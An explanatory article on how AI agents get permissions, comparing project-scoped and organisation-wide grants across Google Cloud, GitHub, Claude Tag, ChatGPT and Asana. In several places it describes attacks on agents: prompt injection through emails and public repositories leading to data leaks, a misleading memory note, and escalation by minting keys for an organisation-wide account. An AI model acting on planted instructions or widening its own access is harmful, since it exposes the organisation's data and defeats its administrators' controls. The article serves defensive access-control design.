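# Project-Scoped and Organisation-Wide Authority for AI Agents

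## Background: how an AI agent gets its permissions

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, decides what to do next and other programs carry out the decision. Companies use agents to fix code, answer support tickets, keep records up to date and plan work across teams. These jobs require permissions in the company's systems. An administrator can limit an agent to one project or give it access to the whole organisation. The access can end with the task or last until somebody removes it.

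The choice between project-scoped and organisation-wide authority matters because an agent can only damage what it can access. This is roughly the position of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide treats an agent's privileges as what determines how much risk it brings, and advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

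### One request from start to finish

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where many companies keep their source code, as its running example. A developer asks the assistant to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, which is GitHub's name for the store that holds a codebase.

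The assistant's application sends the model the developer's words and a list of tools, which are operations the application makes available to the model, such as listing issues or editing a file. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, here the name of the repository. Ordinary code receives the request and performs the operation, since the model runs nothing itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains.

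In this case the code turns the model's output into a web request to GitHub and attaches a credential. A credential is the key, token or account through which an agent uses its permissions. GitHub checks the credential and returns the issues. The application passes them back to the model, which may generate another tool call. This repeats until the model produces an answer or the application stops it.

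Permissions, grants and credentials are easy to confuse. A permission is an operation that an identity may perform on a resource, such as reading the issues of one repository. A grant is the decision to give an identity one or more permissions. To use those permissions, the tool presents a credential with each request, perhaps months after somebody made the grant.

An agent's identity is an account, and there are several kinds. The agent can use the account of the person it works for, a service account, which an organisation creates for a program rather than a person, or an agent identity, which belongs to that agent alone. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity with a named human owner over a shared secret or a reused service account, largely so that investigators can later establish which agent did what and under whose authority.

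An agent's reach is everything it is able to do at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool available to it. An agent's reach can far exceed what its task requires. If the developer in the example connects the assistant using a classic personal access token (an older type of GitHub credential) with the general "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the developer can access. By Parkinson and colleagues' count, the summary needs two read-only tools in one repository.

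### What the target system checks

GitHub receives the credential and the request but not the developer's instruction, so it cannot check whether the request fits the task. If the assistant had tried to overwrite a file in an unrelated repository, GitHub would have run the same check on the same token and allowed it.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies how to use bearer tokens, a common type of credential, in a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing a password. The token represents a grant, including its scope and duration. The server validates the token and, if it is valid, serves the request. It returns one error if the token has expired and another if the token's scope is too narrow for the request. The specification has no field for the purpose of the request, so the server's check doesn't cover it, and any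 party that holds the token can use it exactly as any other holder could.

The idea predates the web. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a guard at a door who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. It compares the things behind the door to diamonds in a single vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of them.

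*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that accepts a fixed key cannot tell whether a call comes from the intended agent or a hijacked one, or whether an attacker's text prompted it. Some tokens work only for a client that also proves it holds a secret key, which makes a stolen token much less useful. This proof concerns who is calling, not whether the call serves the purpose for which the person delegated the work. A token's scope is usually too coarse to settle that either. For example, permission to send email does not normally specify the message, the recipient or the task.

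The Australian Signals Directorate's guide describes a scenario in which an organisation gives an agent broad write access to company devices so that it can install security patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Its permissions cover both actions, so no system along the way has a basis for blocking either one.

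The model's choice of a tool call cannot also serve as authorisation for it. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as a proposal that another component must allow or refuse. That component can be the target system, which decides based on the grant, or an extra checkpoint between the model and the target which, unlike the target, has information about the task. By contrast, an instruction in the agent's prompt to stay within one project does not change what the agent's credential gives access to.

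### Least privilege and the move to roles

If the target system accepts any valid credential, the obvious precaution is to have each credential grant as little access as possible. In the classic statement of this precaution, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Least privilege, as this is known, is one of the eight design principles in their paper.

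Their main reason was that the principle limits the harm an accident or error can do. It also reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interfere with one another, and it leaves fewer programs to examine after somebody misuses a privilege. One of their examples is an airline reservation clerk, who needs to book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. The airline may still withhold the power to print a list of all reservations, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

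They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and acknowledged a lasting difficulty. Permissions have to change while people are working. An owner who withdraws access at once may interrupt the user's work, but waiting until the user has finished leaves a sensitive file open in the meantime.

Large organisations needed access controls that an administrator could manage. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), both at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described role-based access control as an alternative to letting individual users decide who else may see what. A role is a named bundle of permissions that corresponds to a job. A bank's "teller" role might allow deposits, and its "accounting supervisor" role might allow corrections to past entries. When a teller changes department, the administrator changes that person's role and leaves the role's permissions unchanged.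 According to NIST, the work consists of finding out what people in particular jobs must do and assigning employees to the proper roles. IBM, Siemens and other vendors began developing products on this model in 1994.

Supporters presented roles as a way to achieve least privilege. NIST's 1995 bulletin *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control* describes identifying a user's job functions, determining the minimum privileges those functions require, and restricting the user to those privileges. It adds that in less precise systems, people may get more access than they need because tailoring it is difficult or costly. The bulletin uses "job" to mean a post in an organisation, whereas in the 1975 wording it can easily mean a single piece of work. A role has to cover everything its holder may need to do in that post, so at any given moment it covers much that the holder is not doing.

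Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, calls this a compromise that organisations made because scoping access to each task was infeasible for people. Employees pick up tasks in meetings and conversations and switch between them all day. If an administrator had to hear of every switch, work out which permissions the new task required, grant them, and remove the old ones, little work would get done.

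Even for people and ordinary software, the result falls well short of the principle. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of their cloud permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. The excess can last for years because, as they note, the holders never use most of it.

### Width and duration

Permission grants differ in how many projects they cover and how long they last. A project-scoped grant covers only the resources of one or more named projects. An organisation-wide grant covers every project, usually including projects created later, because permissions granted at the organisation level commonly pass down to everything within it. A grant of either scope can end with one task or give the agent standing authority, which persists between tasks until someone removes it.

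| | Ends with the task | Stands until someone removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **One project** | An agent repairs a failing build in the payments repository and loses its write access when the repair is finished. | An agent sorts incoming bug reports for the payments team all year round. |
| **Every project** | An agent searches all repositories once for a leaked password and loses its read access when the search is over. | An agent that coordinates the company's work can read and edit every team's plans at any time. |

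The two limits protect against different things. Suppose an attacker gains control of an agent overnight, when it has no work to do. If its access ended with the last task, the attacker gets nothing, however wide that access was during the day. If it has standing access to one project, the attacker can start immediately but has to stay there. The agent in the bottom right-hand corner of the table has neither protection. (What the agent may do within its scope is a further matter. An hour of permission to delete things in one project can be worse than a year of permission to read them.)

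An agent's authority lasts as long as its grant, which can be longer than the lifetime of a credential. In Jones and Hardt's sample exchange, the access token expires after 3,600 seconds, but it comes with a refresh token that the program can use to get a new access token. Such an agent has standing authority, renewed hourly, unless somebody withdraws the grant.

An agent can keep the same identity while its permissions change. Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every task, because the organisation needs one continuous record of each agent. It recommends keeping the account, giving it a minimal role by default, and adding higher privileges that expire when the task is complete.

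### Why agents strain these arrangements

Software has had its own accounts for decades, and the permissions of a conventional service account are comparatively easy to match to its needs. Such an account, as Surapani and colleagues describe it, runs a stable program against predefined resources. An engineer can read the program and list what it needs. An agent's model works out its steps during the task, choosing among tools and revising the plan as results come back, so an engineer can't find those steps by reading the program.

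This makes it hard to list an agent's permissions in advance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a NIST concept paper, asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". It put the question out for public comment and did not answer it. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session by one of its co-authors.

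Agents also change tasks often, and the permissions they need change too. In the GitHub example, a token that can only read one repository is ideal for the summary. But the developer's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. Each time, somebody must issue a new grant or the agent must stop. A broad token issued once avoids these interruptions, which is a large part of its appeal.

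An agent's speed also makes excess permissions harder to catch. Microsoft points out that agents chain actions across several systems while no single person approves each step. An employee with too many permissions works at human pace, and a colleague may notice something odd, but an agent can move through several systems before anyone looks. Checking permissions only once adds to the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system evaluates permissions at start-up and not at each call, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is out of date. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had already argued that a system should check every access to every object and be suspicious of remembered authority checks.

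The last difficulty, which has no close parallel in older software, is that text written by outsiders, such as emails, web pages and support tickets, can change what an agent does when it reads them. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in material that the model will read. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Giving an agent permission to read an inbox therefore also gives strangers a way to try to direct it.

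Parkinson and colleagues report a case on GitHub in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The attacker didn't need to steal a password, because the agent already held a token that gave it access to the private repositories. A token limited to reading that one public repository would have prevented the attack, they argue, though it would also have been too narrow for the developer's next task.

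Permissions are in one respect easier to fit to agents than to people, because agents' tasks arrive as text that software can read. Noyan argues that this makes agents the first kind of account-holder for which an organisation could enforce access task by task. A program could read the task and work out the permissions before the agent starts, without an administrator. But an attacker who can influence the task description can also influence the permissions, and Noyan accepts that a classifier reading a poisoned description will grant too much access.

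## What project scope and organisation-wide scope let an agent reach

A project-scoped grant covers only the projects it lists by name, whereas an organisation-wide grant covers whatever belongs to the organisation when the agent makes a request. If an administrator separately gives an agent the same role on each of a company's 20 projects, the agent can do exactly what it could do in those projects with that role on the organisation. If somebody then creates another project, only the organisation-wide role would cover it.

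What counts as a project depends on the platform. In Google Cloud, a project is a container for resources such as databases and virtual machines. On GitHub, the nearest equivalent is a repository. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's shared agent for Slack, it is a channel. On all three, an administrator can grant permissions at a higher level, and the platform applies them to everything below.

### How access passes down the tree

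Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* describes a tree with the organisation, usually a company, at the top. Folders are an optional level below it. They often correspond to departments or teams and can contain other folders. Projects sit inside folders or directly under the organisation, and contain the resources that do the work. Everything except the organisation has exactly one parent.

Administrators give access by attaching allow policies to this tree. An allow policy is a list that pairs identities with roles. An agent's service account might appear in the policy of one storage bucket (a container for files), or in the policy of the project, folder or organisation above it. Each resource inherits its parent's policy. The effective policy, meaning the one that actually applies, is the union of the policy on the resource and the policy it inherits, as Google Cloud's *Using resource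 hierarchy for access control* explains. If P(r) is the set of role assignments attached directly to a resource r, and E(r) is the set that applies there, then

E(r) = P(r) ∪ E(parent of r)

and at the top of the tree, where there is no parent, E is the same as P.

When an agent tries to delete a file in a bucket, Google Cloud looks for a role assignment that gives the agent permission to delete files there. One assignment is enough, whether it is on the bucket, the project, a folder or the organisation.

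Because allow policies combine as a union, a policy lower in the tree cannot take away permissions that a higher one grants. Google Cloud notes that an agent allowed to administer virtual machines at the project level can administer every machine in the project, regardless of the allow policy on each machine. Likewise, an agent with the Editor role on a project keeps all of that role's permissions on a resource even if someone also gives it the weaker Viewer role there.

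A team therefore cannot keep an organisation-wide agent out of its project with a stricter allow policy. The team may not even know about the agent, because seeing inherited policies requires permission to view the policies of the folders and organisation above the project.

Blocking access that an identity inherits from a higher level requires a deny policy. Google Cloud's *Deny policies* describes rules that the platform checks before any allow policy. If a rule matches a request, the platform blocks it, whatever roles the identity has. An administrator can attach a deny policy to a project, a folder or the organisation, and everything below inherits it. In one example, a company lets a group of engineers manage service account keys throughout a folder, then attaches a deny policy to the project example-prod. The engineers can create and delete keys in example-dev and example-test but not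 in example-prod. The company can also exempt a smaller group from the rule.

Deny policies have two weaknesses as a way of narrowing a wide grant. Google Cloud allows only some permissions to be denied, so an administrator must check that the worrying ones are on its list. And a deny policy attached to one project protects only that project, while the wide grant also covers new ones. An administrator can instead write an organisation-wide rule that blocks, say, deletion in any project tagged "prod", but somebody must remember to tag each new project.

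### Twenty projects, then twenty-one

Suppose a company has four folders, each containing five projects, and each project has six storage buckets. The company gives an agent the Storage Object Admin role, which lets it read, add and delete any file in any bucket the grant covers. The number of buckets the agent can reach depends on where in the hierarchy the administrator assigns the role.

| Where the agent has the role | Grants made | Buckets in reach with 20 projects | Buckets in reach with 21 projects |
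|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| One folder | 1 | 30 | 30, or 36 if the new project is in that folder |
| Each of the 20 projects separately | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| The organisation | 1 | 120 | 126 |

Assigning the role on the organisation instead of one project takes the same effort and gives the agent access to 20 times as many buckets. Twenty separate grants are more work to set up and to change, which gives an administrator a reason to choose the single organisation-wide grant. Google Cloud recommends the folder level for a role that has to span several projects, and generally advises granting roles at the smallest scope needed.

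Now an employee in the personnel department creates the twenty-first project to analyse salaries. The new project belongs to the organisation by default, so the agent can read and delete the salary files as soon as they are added, even though nobody decided to give it that access. An auditor would find no change in the organisation's allow policy, which still assigns the agent the same role.

According to Google Cloud, a new organisation's initial policy lets every user in the company's domain create projects, not just administrators. Unless somebody changes that default, any employee can extend an organisation-wide agent's reach by creating a project, and may not know that the agent exists.

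A deny policy reduces the agent's reach somewhat. If the company forbids the agent to delete files in two finance projects, and a deny policy can block that permission, the agent can still read all 120 of the original buckets but can delete files in only 108. With the new project, it can delete files in 114 of 126 buckets.

Counting buckets doesn't measure how powerful the role is. The permission to set the allow policy deserves particular caution. Google Cloud's *Access control for organization resources with IAM* warns that whoever has it can grant all other permissions. An agent with that permission on a single project could give itself any role there. If it had the permission on the organisation, it could give itself any role in all 21 projects, so a count of what it can reach now would be a poor guide to what it could reach a minute later.

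### Apps and tokens on GitHub

A company that wants an agent to have its own identity on GitHub can run it as a GitHub App, a registered program that gets its permissions when an organisation installs it. According to GitHub, the person installing the app chooses between "All repositories" and "Only select repositories". Organisation owners can choose either. A repository administrator can install some apps without an owner's help, but only on repositories they administer.

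GitHub's "All repositories" setting works much like a role on the organisation in Google Cloud, and it is similarly hard to narrow. GitHub returns an error if an administrator tries to remove one repository from an app that has all of them, using the interface for managing apps across a large company. The administrator has to switch the app to a list of selected repositories.

An app limited to selected repositories also gets access to any repository it creates and can read every public repository on GitHub, as GitHub's installation guide notes. Reading public repositories is harmless for ordinary software but can be risky for an agent, because an agent on one private repository can also read text that strangers have written anywhere on GitHub, and that text may contain planted instructions.

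The app needs an installation token to do anything, and the token expires after one hour. By default, it covers every repository in the installation and all the app's permissions there. According to GitHub, the program requesting the token can limit it to up to 500 named repositories and a subset of the permissions, but cannot get more access than the installation has. A company could therefore install an agent on all its repositories and issue a token for just one of them each time the agent starts a task.

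Limiting a token to one repository restricts the agent only if the agent can't read the app's private key, which the app uses to prove its identity when it requests tokens. A separate program can keep the key and pass the agent only the finished token, in which case the agent can reach one private repository. If the agent can read the key, it can request a token for the entire installation.

Many developers connect an agent with a personal access token instead of an app. The token works under the developer's own account, so it can't give the agent more access than the developer has. A classic token gives access to all repositories in the organisations the developer can access, plus the developer's personal repositories, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens as an alternative, it said classic tokens had broad scopes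 and could last forever. A fine-grained token covers the resources of a single user or organisation. The developer must choose specific permissions and can limit the token to named repositories, and an organisation can require approval first.

The difference is large in practice. Parkinson and colleagues count an agent's authority in pairs, each made up of an operation and a resource. The coding assistant that summarises one repository's issues needs two such pairs. With a classic token it has some 40 tools, 16 of them for writing, and in Parkinson and colleagues' worked example the user has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. On those figures the agent has up to 2,000 pairs, 800 of which can change something. (The true number is somewhat lower, since some tools don't act on a repository and the user may not have write access everywhere.)

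GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but they cannot yet replace classic ones entirely. GitHub says a fine-grained token can't be used to access several organisations at once, to contribute to a public repository where the user is not a member, or to work as an outside collaborator. A developer whose agent needs to do any of these things has to use a classic token or set up an app. Other code-hosting platforms also offer a choice between narrower and broader tokens. For GitLab, Anthropic tells administrators to connect Claude with either a project access token or a group access token, and to choose between read-only and read-write access.

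Administrators who want to know what an agent can reach should check its token, because the list of tools shown to the model is a poor guide. GitHub (2026) announced in January that the GitHub MCP Server, a program that makes GitHub's operations available to agents as tools, checks a classic token's scopes at start-up and hides the tools those scopes rule out. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub refuses any calls the token does not permit. An agent with a narrower token may well be shown more tools than one with a broader token.

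### Levels of access in Claude Tag

Slack divides a company's conversations into workspaces, and each workspace into channels. Claude Tag, which is in public beta, uses the same divisions for its access levels. An administrator assembles a bundle, which Anthropic's glossary defines as a named set of connections to other services, code repositories, permitted web domains, plugins and instructions. The administrator then applies the bundle to the company's entire Slack, to one workspace or to one channel.

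A channel gets every bundle applied to it, to its workspace and to Slack as a whole, so access adds up across levels as it does in Google Cloud. Suppose a company applies a bundle with its document store to all of Slack, one with its issue tracker to the engineering workspace, and one with its production monitoring to a private incidents channel in that workspace. Claude can use all three services in the incidents channel, the document store and issue tracker in the other engineering channels, and only the document store everywhere else. Anthropic explains that removing a bundle from a channel doesn't remove access granted at the levels above. The broadest level therefore deserves the most thought, even though Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) favours generous access from the start.

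Credentials are an exception to the union. When two bundles contain credentials for the same service, Claude uses the one from the narrowest level, and if the service rejects it, Claude does not try the other. A company can use this to reduce access in one place, which adding an allow policy in Google Cloud cannot do. For example, if the workspace bundle has a key that can write to the data warehouse and a general channel's bundle has a read-only key, Claude can only read the warehouse in that channel.

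Some grants in Claude Tag expand automatically. According to Anthropic's setup instructions, an administrator can connect every repository in a GitHub installation, including those the company adds later. An owner can also attach a bundle to a name pattern, so that Claude gets the incident-response bundle in any of its current or future channels whose names start with "inc-". Anthropic warns that anyone who can rename a channel can move it into such a pattern. This means a person with no authority over credentials can change what an agent can reach. Anthropic advises keeping powerful credentials out of bundles attached to broad patterns.

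Private channels are more strictly separated than public ones. Anthropic says each private channel has its own agent identity, while the public channels in a workspace share one. Claude must be in a channel to read its full history, but Anthropic notes that a workspace search can return content from public channels Claude has not joined.

### Cases at the boundary

Resources that teams share may not fit neatly under either scope. Suppose a payments team and an analytics team use the same customer database. In Google Cloud a resource has exactly one parent, so the database belongs to one of their projects, say payments. An agent with a suitable role on the payments project can change the database and ruin the analytics team's reports, even though it has no access to the analytics project. An agent scoped to analytics can't access the database unless it gets a further grant or can use another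 account that has one.

Project scope defines exactly which resources the agent can reach, but not whose work the agent could harm. Google Cloud advises companies to group resources in a project when they share a trust boundary, meaning that people who may use one can reasonably be trusted with the rest. On that advice, the shared database should probably have its own project. Access to it would then be a separate decision for both teams.

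The same advice applies when a project contains both a test system and the production system that customers depend on. An agent that experiments on the test system can use the same role to delete the production system, even though its grant is limited to one project. Google Cloud lets an administrator make a role conditional on a tag. In one of its examples, a policy on the organisation grants an administrative role only for resources tagged "dev". This protects production only while the tags are correct. Separate projects are safer, because forgetting a tag then does not give the agent access to the production system.

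A conditional grant of this kind also doesn't fit neatly into either category. The administrator makes it at the organisation level, but it covers only part of the organisation. It isn't project-scoped either, because it names no projects. It grows whenever somebody attaches the tag to something new, and Claude Tag's name patterns work the same way. People who can tag a resource or rename a channel therefore help decide what the agent can reach, and a company should count them among its administrators.

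A project-scoped grant can also lead to organisation-wide reach. Suppose an agent may create keys for the service accounts in one project, and one of those accounts has a role on the organisation. The agent can create a key for that account and use it to act in every project. A password for a wider system has the same effect if somebody has left it in a file the agent can read. In both cases the agent can do whatever the credential allows, without anyone changing its own grant. Parkinson and colleagues list tokens retained by tool servers and credentials inside tools as reasons why actual authority may exceed what the issuer has recorded. "Project-scoped" therefore describes the grant, and it is only safe to call the agent itself project-scoped if somebody has checked what credentials and tools the project contains.

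One partial remedy is to keep credentials where the agent can't read them. In Claude Tag, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the credentials that administrators provide stay outside it. Anthropic explains that a proxy at the sandbox's edge checks each outgoing request (GitHub traffic goes through a separate one) and adds the right credential if a rule allows it. The agent can still do whatever the rules permit with that credential, but it cannot copy the credential and use it elsewhere. This doesn't hide a password in a file that Claude has permission to read. But Claude could use such a password only with a service it can already contact, because the proxy blocks web addresses that no rule or setting allows.

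An agent's memory can carry information from one project to another after its access to the first has ended. Suppose an agent reads project A's design documents in the morning and works on project B in the afternoon. Even if it has no permissions left in A, the documents may still be in its context (the text the model is currently working from) or in notes it has saved, in which case it can still disclose what they contain.

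Parkinson and colleagues propose that the system record the kinds of material an agent has been able to read during a session, and keep that record until it discards the agent's context. In their simulated example, an agent loses access to private repositories shortly after minute 110. At minute 125 it tries to open a pull request (a proposed code change) in a public repository, and the system refuses because the session may still contain private code. They acknowledge that this method only approximates the actual flow of information and cannot track data the agent has passed to an unrelated account.

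Claude Tag instead separates memory by channel. Notes about one channel stay there, and Claude saves what it learns in a private channel only to that channel's notes. From a public channel, it can also save workspace notes, which Anthropic says it reads in every channel of the workspace, including private ones. This protects private information from wider circulation, but someone in a public channel could have Claude save a misleading note that it later reads in a private channel, where it may have much stronger credentials.

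## Whose permissions apply when one agent works for many people

Several people often share one agent, each with their own permissions. A personnel manager might ask an agent a question in an engineering channel, where each has access that the other lacks, the manager to salary files and the agent to code. The platform needs a rule for which permissions apply.

There are three rules in common use. An agent that acts as the user has the requester's permissions. An agent that uses its own permissions has the same access whoever asks. Under the both-must-allow rule, the agent can do only what the requester and the agent are each permitted to do. If U is the set of things the user may do, and A is the set of things the agent may do, then the agent's effective access E is:

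- Act as the user: E = U
- Own permissions: E = A
- Both must allow: E = U ∩ A

Suppose the personnel manager is called Lena, and the company has five resources. Counting only permission to read,

U = {roadmap, issue tracker, salary file}

A = {roadmap, issue tracker, payments repository, data warehouse}

If the agent acts as Lena, it can read three resources, including a salary file that nobody meant to give it. If it uses its own permissions, it can read four, two of which Lena can't open. If Lena's permissions and the agent's must both allow access, it can read only the roadmap and the issue tracker.

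### The confused deputy

The risk in letting an agent use its own permissions for other people long predates AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted its compiler, a program that translates code, to record statistics about how people used it. The company therefore gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's home directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing file.

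The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence to write there, and the debugging output replaced the company's billing information.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. In the notation above, its access was U ∪ A, wider than any of the three rules allows. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

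An agent with its own permissions can be a confused deputy for anything that it can access but the user can't (anything in A but not in U). In the example, Lena can't open the payments repository, but she can ask the agent what is in it. The other two rules prevent this because neither gives the agent access to anything Lena can't open.

Preventing it has a drawback, which Hardy's story also shows. If the operating system had required both the user and the compiler to have permission, the billing file would have been safe, but the compiler could no longer have recorded its statistics, because ordinary users had no good reason to be allowed to write to the statistics file either. A deputy is useful partly because it can do things its users can't. For example, someone in customer support may reasonably want an agent to check the code and explain why a payment failed, even though they don't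 have access to the code themselves.

Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each request, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler.

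All three rules still allow another kind of confusion, in which the agent follows instructions from text it reads rather than from the requester. In the GitHub attack described in the background section, a stranger directed an agent that had its own user's permissions. In such an attack, the choice of rule only determines how much the attacker can reach.

### OpenAI's two account types

Teams build workspace agents in ChatGPT for repeatable work. The builder chooses between two account types for each connected app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in to the app, and the agent acts as that person. With an agent-owned account, the agent uses a shared connection and nobody has to sign in during the run. One agent can therefore act as the user in the calendar and use a shared account in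 the issue tracker.

The name "agent-owned" is slightly misleading, because a builder can set up the shared connection with a personal account. Everyone who uses the agent then gets the builder's access to that app. If Lena connected the company's file store this way, a colleague could use the agent to read any salary files she can open. OpenAI warns about this and recommends a service account with only the access the agent needs.

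Builders can narrow a shared connection further with action constraints, such as letting the agent read only one document or send email only to one domain. These constraints limit what the agent can request but don't filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, blocking searches for the word "confidential" doesn't stop a different search from returning an email that contains it.

In Slack, every app must use a shared connection because, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who invokes the agent. A team that moves its agent from ChatGPT into Slack may therefore have to change whose permissions the agent uses.

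### Asana's bound

Asana makes software for planning and tracking work, and people can assign tasks to its AI agents, called AI Teammates, much as they would to a colleague. According to Asana's *AI Agents Built for Teams* (2026), a Teammate can't access anything that the person who triggers it can't. Inside Asana, the both-must-allow rule applies, so if Lena asks about a private project, the Teammate can use information from it only if she and the Teammate both have access.

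For outside tools such as Google Drive, however, the Teammate uses the requester's own connected account and acts as that user, according to Asana's *Understanding access control, memories, integrations, and approvals for AI Teammates and Dash*.

Asana's engineers argue that the bound lets companies give Teammates broad access with less risk that somebody will use one to see private material. The argument is sound for requesters, because U ∩ A contains nothing outside U, however large A becomes. A company could add every project to A without giving Lena access to anything new.

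But the bound applies to what the Teammate can read, and other people may see what it writes. Asana cautions that everyone with access to a task can see a Teammate's comments on it. *How we checked that AI teammate memory keeps work private*, by the Asana partner firm i.DO, describes a small test of whether a Teammate would reveal private information. One person had a Teammate remember the date of a party from a private task. A colleague without access to the task then asked about the party, pasted a link to the task, and claimed to have permission, but the Teammate did not reveal the date.

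Then the first person joined the conversation and commented that sharing the date was fine. The Teammate now ran with that person's access, found the date and posted it where the colleague could read it. In this case the person had consented, but the same thing would probably happen by accident if somebody with wide access asked an innocent question on a task with a wide audience.

### Claude Tag's shared identity

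In Slack channels, Claude Tag normally uses its own permissions. Anthropic explicitly accepts that a member can therefore ask Claude to read a repository they have no access to, if the channel's settings give Claude access. Anthropic says Claude can likewise read and summarise a document that the member's own account can't open.

Anthropic gives two reasons for not having Claude act as the user. First, agents increasingly work without supervision, scheduling tasks for later and responding to events long after the person who asked has logged off. Second, several people may direct the same work. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging together in a channel, no one person's permissions will always be the right ones.

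These are good reasons not to rely on one person's account, but they count less against a both-must-allow rule, which could check whoever made the latest request. Everyone in the channel would still see the answer, so to rule out showing any of them something they may not see, the company would have to limit Claude to what every member may see. Administrators can do this by hand, and Anthropic mentions the option of matching a channel's access to that of its least-privileged member. If everything in A is also in U for each member, then A and U ∩ A are the same set, and nobody gains access to anything by asking Claude. But when a contractor joins, an administrator may have to reduce what everyone can access through Claude or move the work to another channel.

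Anthropic's original design also kept personal credentials out of channels, so that nobody could use a shared channel to reach someone else's private documents. Claude can now use a member's personal connectors (the tools on that person's Claude account) in a channel, once the member agrees. Anthropic says Claude does this only for the member's own requests, and that the work runs with the member's permissions in a session only the member can open.

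Lena could thus have Claude read the salary file for her in the engineering channel. Her connectors and the channel's together make all five resources available for her task, which is U ∪ A again. Unlike Hardy's compiler, Claude Tag keeps the two authorities separate, and it treats other people's messages in the thread as information, not as instructions for Lena's task. The result still goes to the channel. Lena can choose to review every result first. Otherwise, Claude holds back only results flagged by a sensitive-content check, which doesn't compare the other members' access with hers.

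The main security objection to the channel identity is that the agent uses one credential for everyone in the channel. *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), by the security company Tenable, contrasts this arrangement with Slack's own GitHub integration, which uses each person's GitHub account and shows only what that person may see. With Claude Tag, inviting someone to a channel lets them direct an agent with whatever access the channel has. In most Slack workspaces, any employee can join a public channel and so gain that access. Tenable therefore advises companies to review channel membership together with the agent's access, and to use per-user delegation where the work allows it.

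Tenable also found that for some connectors, such as Google Drive, the shared credential belonged to the administrator who had set up the connection. A may then be far larger than anyone intended, for the same reason as when a builder at one of OpenAI's customers connects a personal account.

Tenable does see an advantage in Claude being able to write only in places an administrator has chosen. By default, anyone in the channel can address Claude, but a company can limit this to members of its Claude organisation, and enterprise customers can restrict it by role. These settings don't change what Claude can reach for the people who are allowed to use it.

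The connected systems can't easily check the permissions of the person making a request. When Claude calls certain cloud services and gateways, it presents an identity token that names the organisation and the channel's agent. According to Anthropic, the token contains nothing about the person behind the request. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says agent identity solves "attribution, not authorization". The company can see that Claude read the repository, but nothing has established that the person asking was entitled to its contents.

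In June 2026 Anthropic said it planned to add a user-level check for organisations with complex clearance rules. Claude would then follow the both-must-allow rule, acting only when both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed the action. Tenable describes the check as an option companies could add, with channel identity remaining available. Anthropic also announced plans for one-off approval of sensitive actions.

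The check does not appear to have shipped by early December 2026. Anthropic still states in its documentation that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked". Its *Release notes* (2026) have no entry for the check up to 12 November, but this is weaker evidence because they also omit the change to personal connectors. For now, a company using Claude Tag should assume that anyone who can direct Claude in a channel can use all of the channel's access.

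### Scheduled tasks and administrators

The rules differ most when there is no requester and when the requester can see everything. The table shows how many resources the agent can read in the example, treating an absent requester as someone with no permissions.

| Rule | Lena asks | Nobody asks | An administrator with access to all five asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as the user | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Own permissions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
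| Both must allow | 2 | 0 | 4 |

An agent that posts a status report every morning needs access to the information it reports on. Claude Tag's scheduled tasks, called routines, use the channel's access rather than their creator's, and anyone in the channel can set one up. In June 2026, Anthropic said that routines continue after their creator leaves the organisation but stop if the creator is removed from the channel. The planned user-level check would have to handle routines too, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how.

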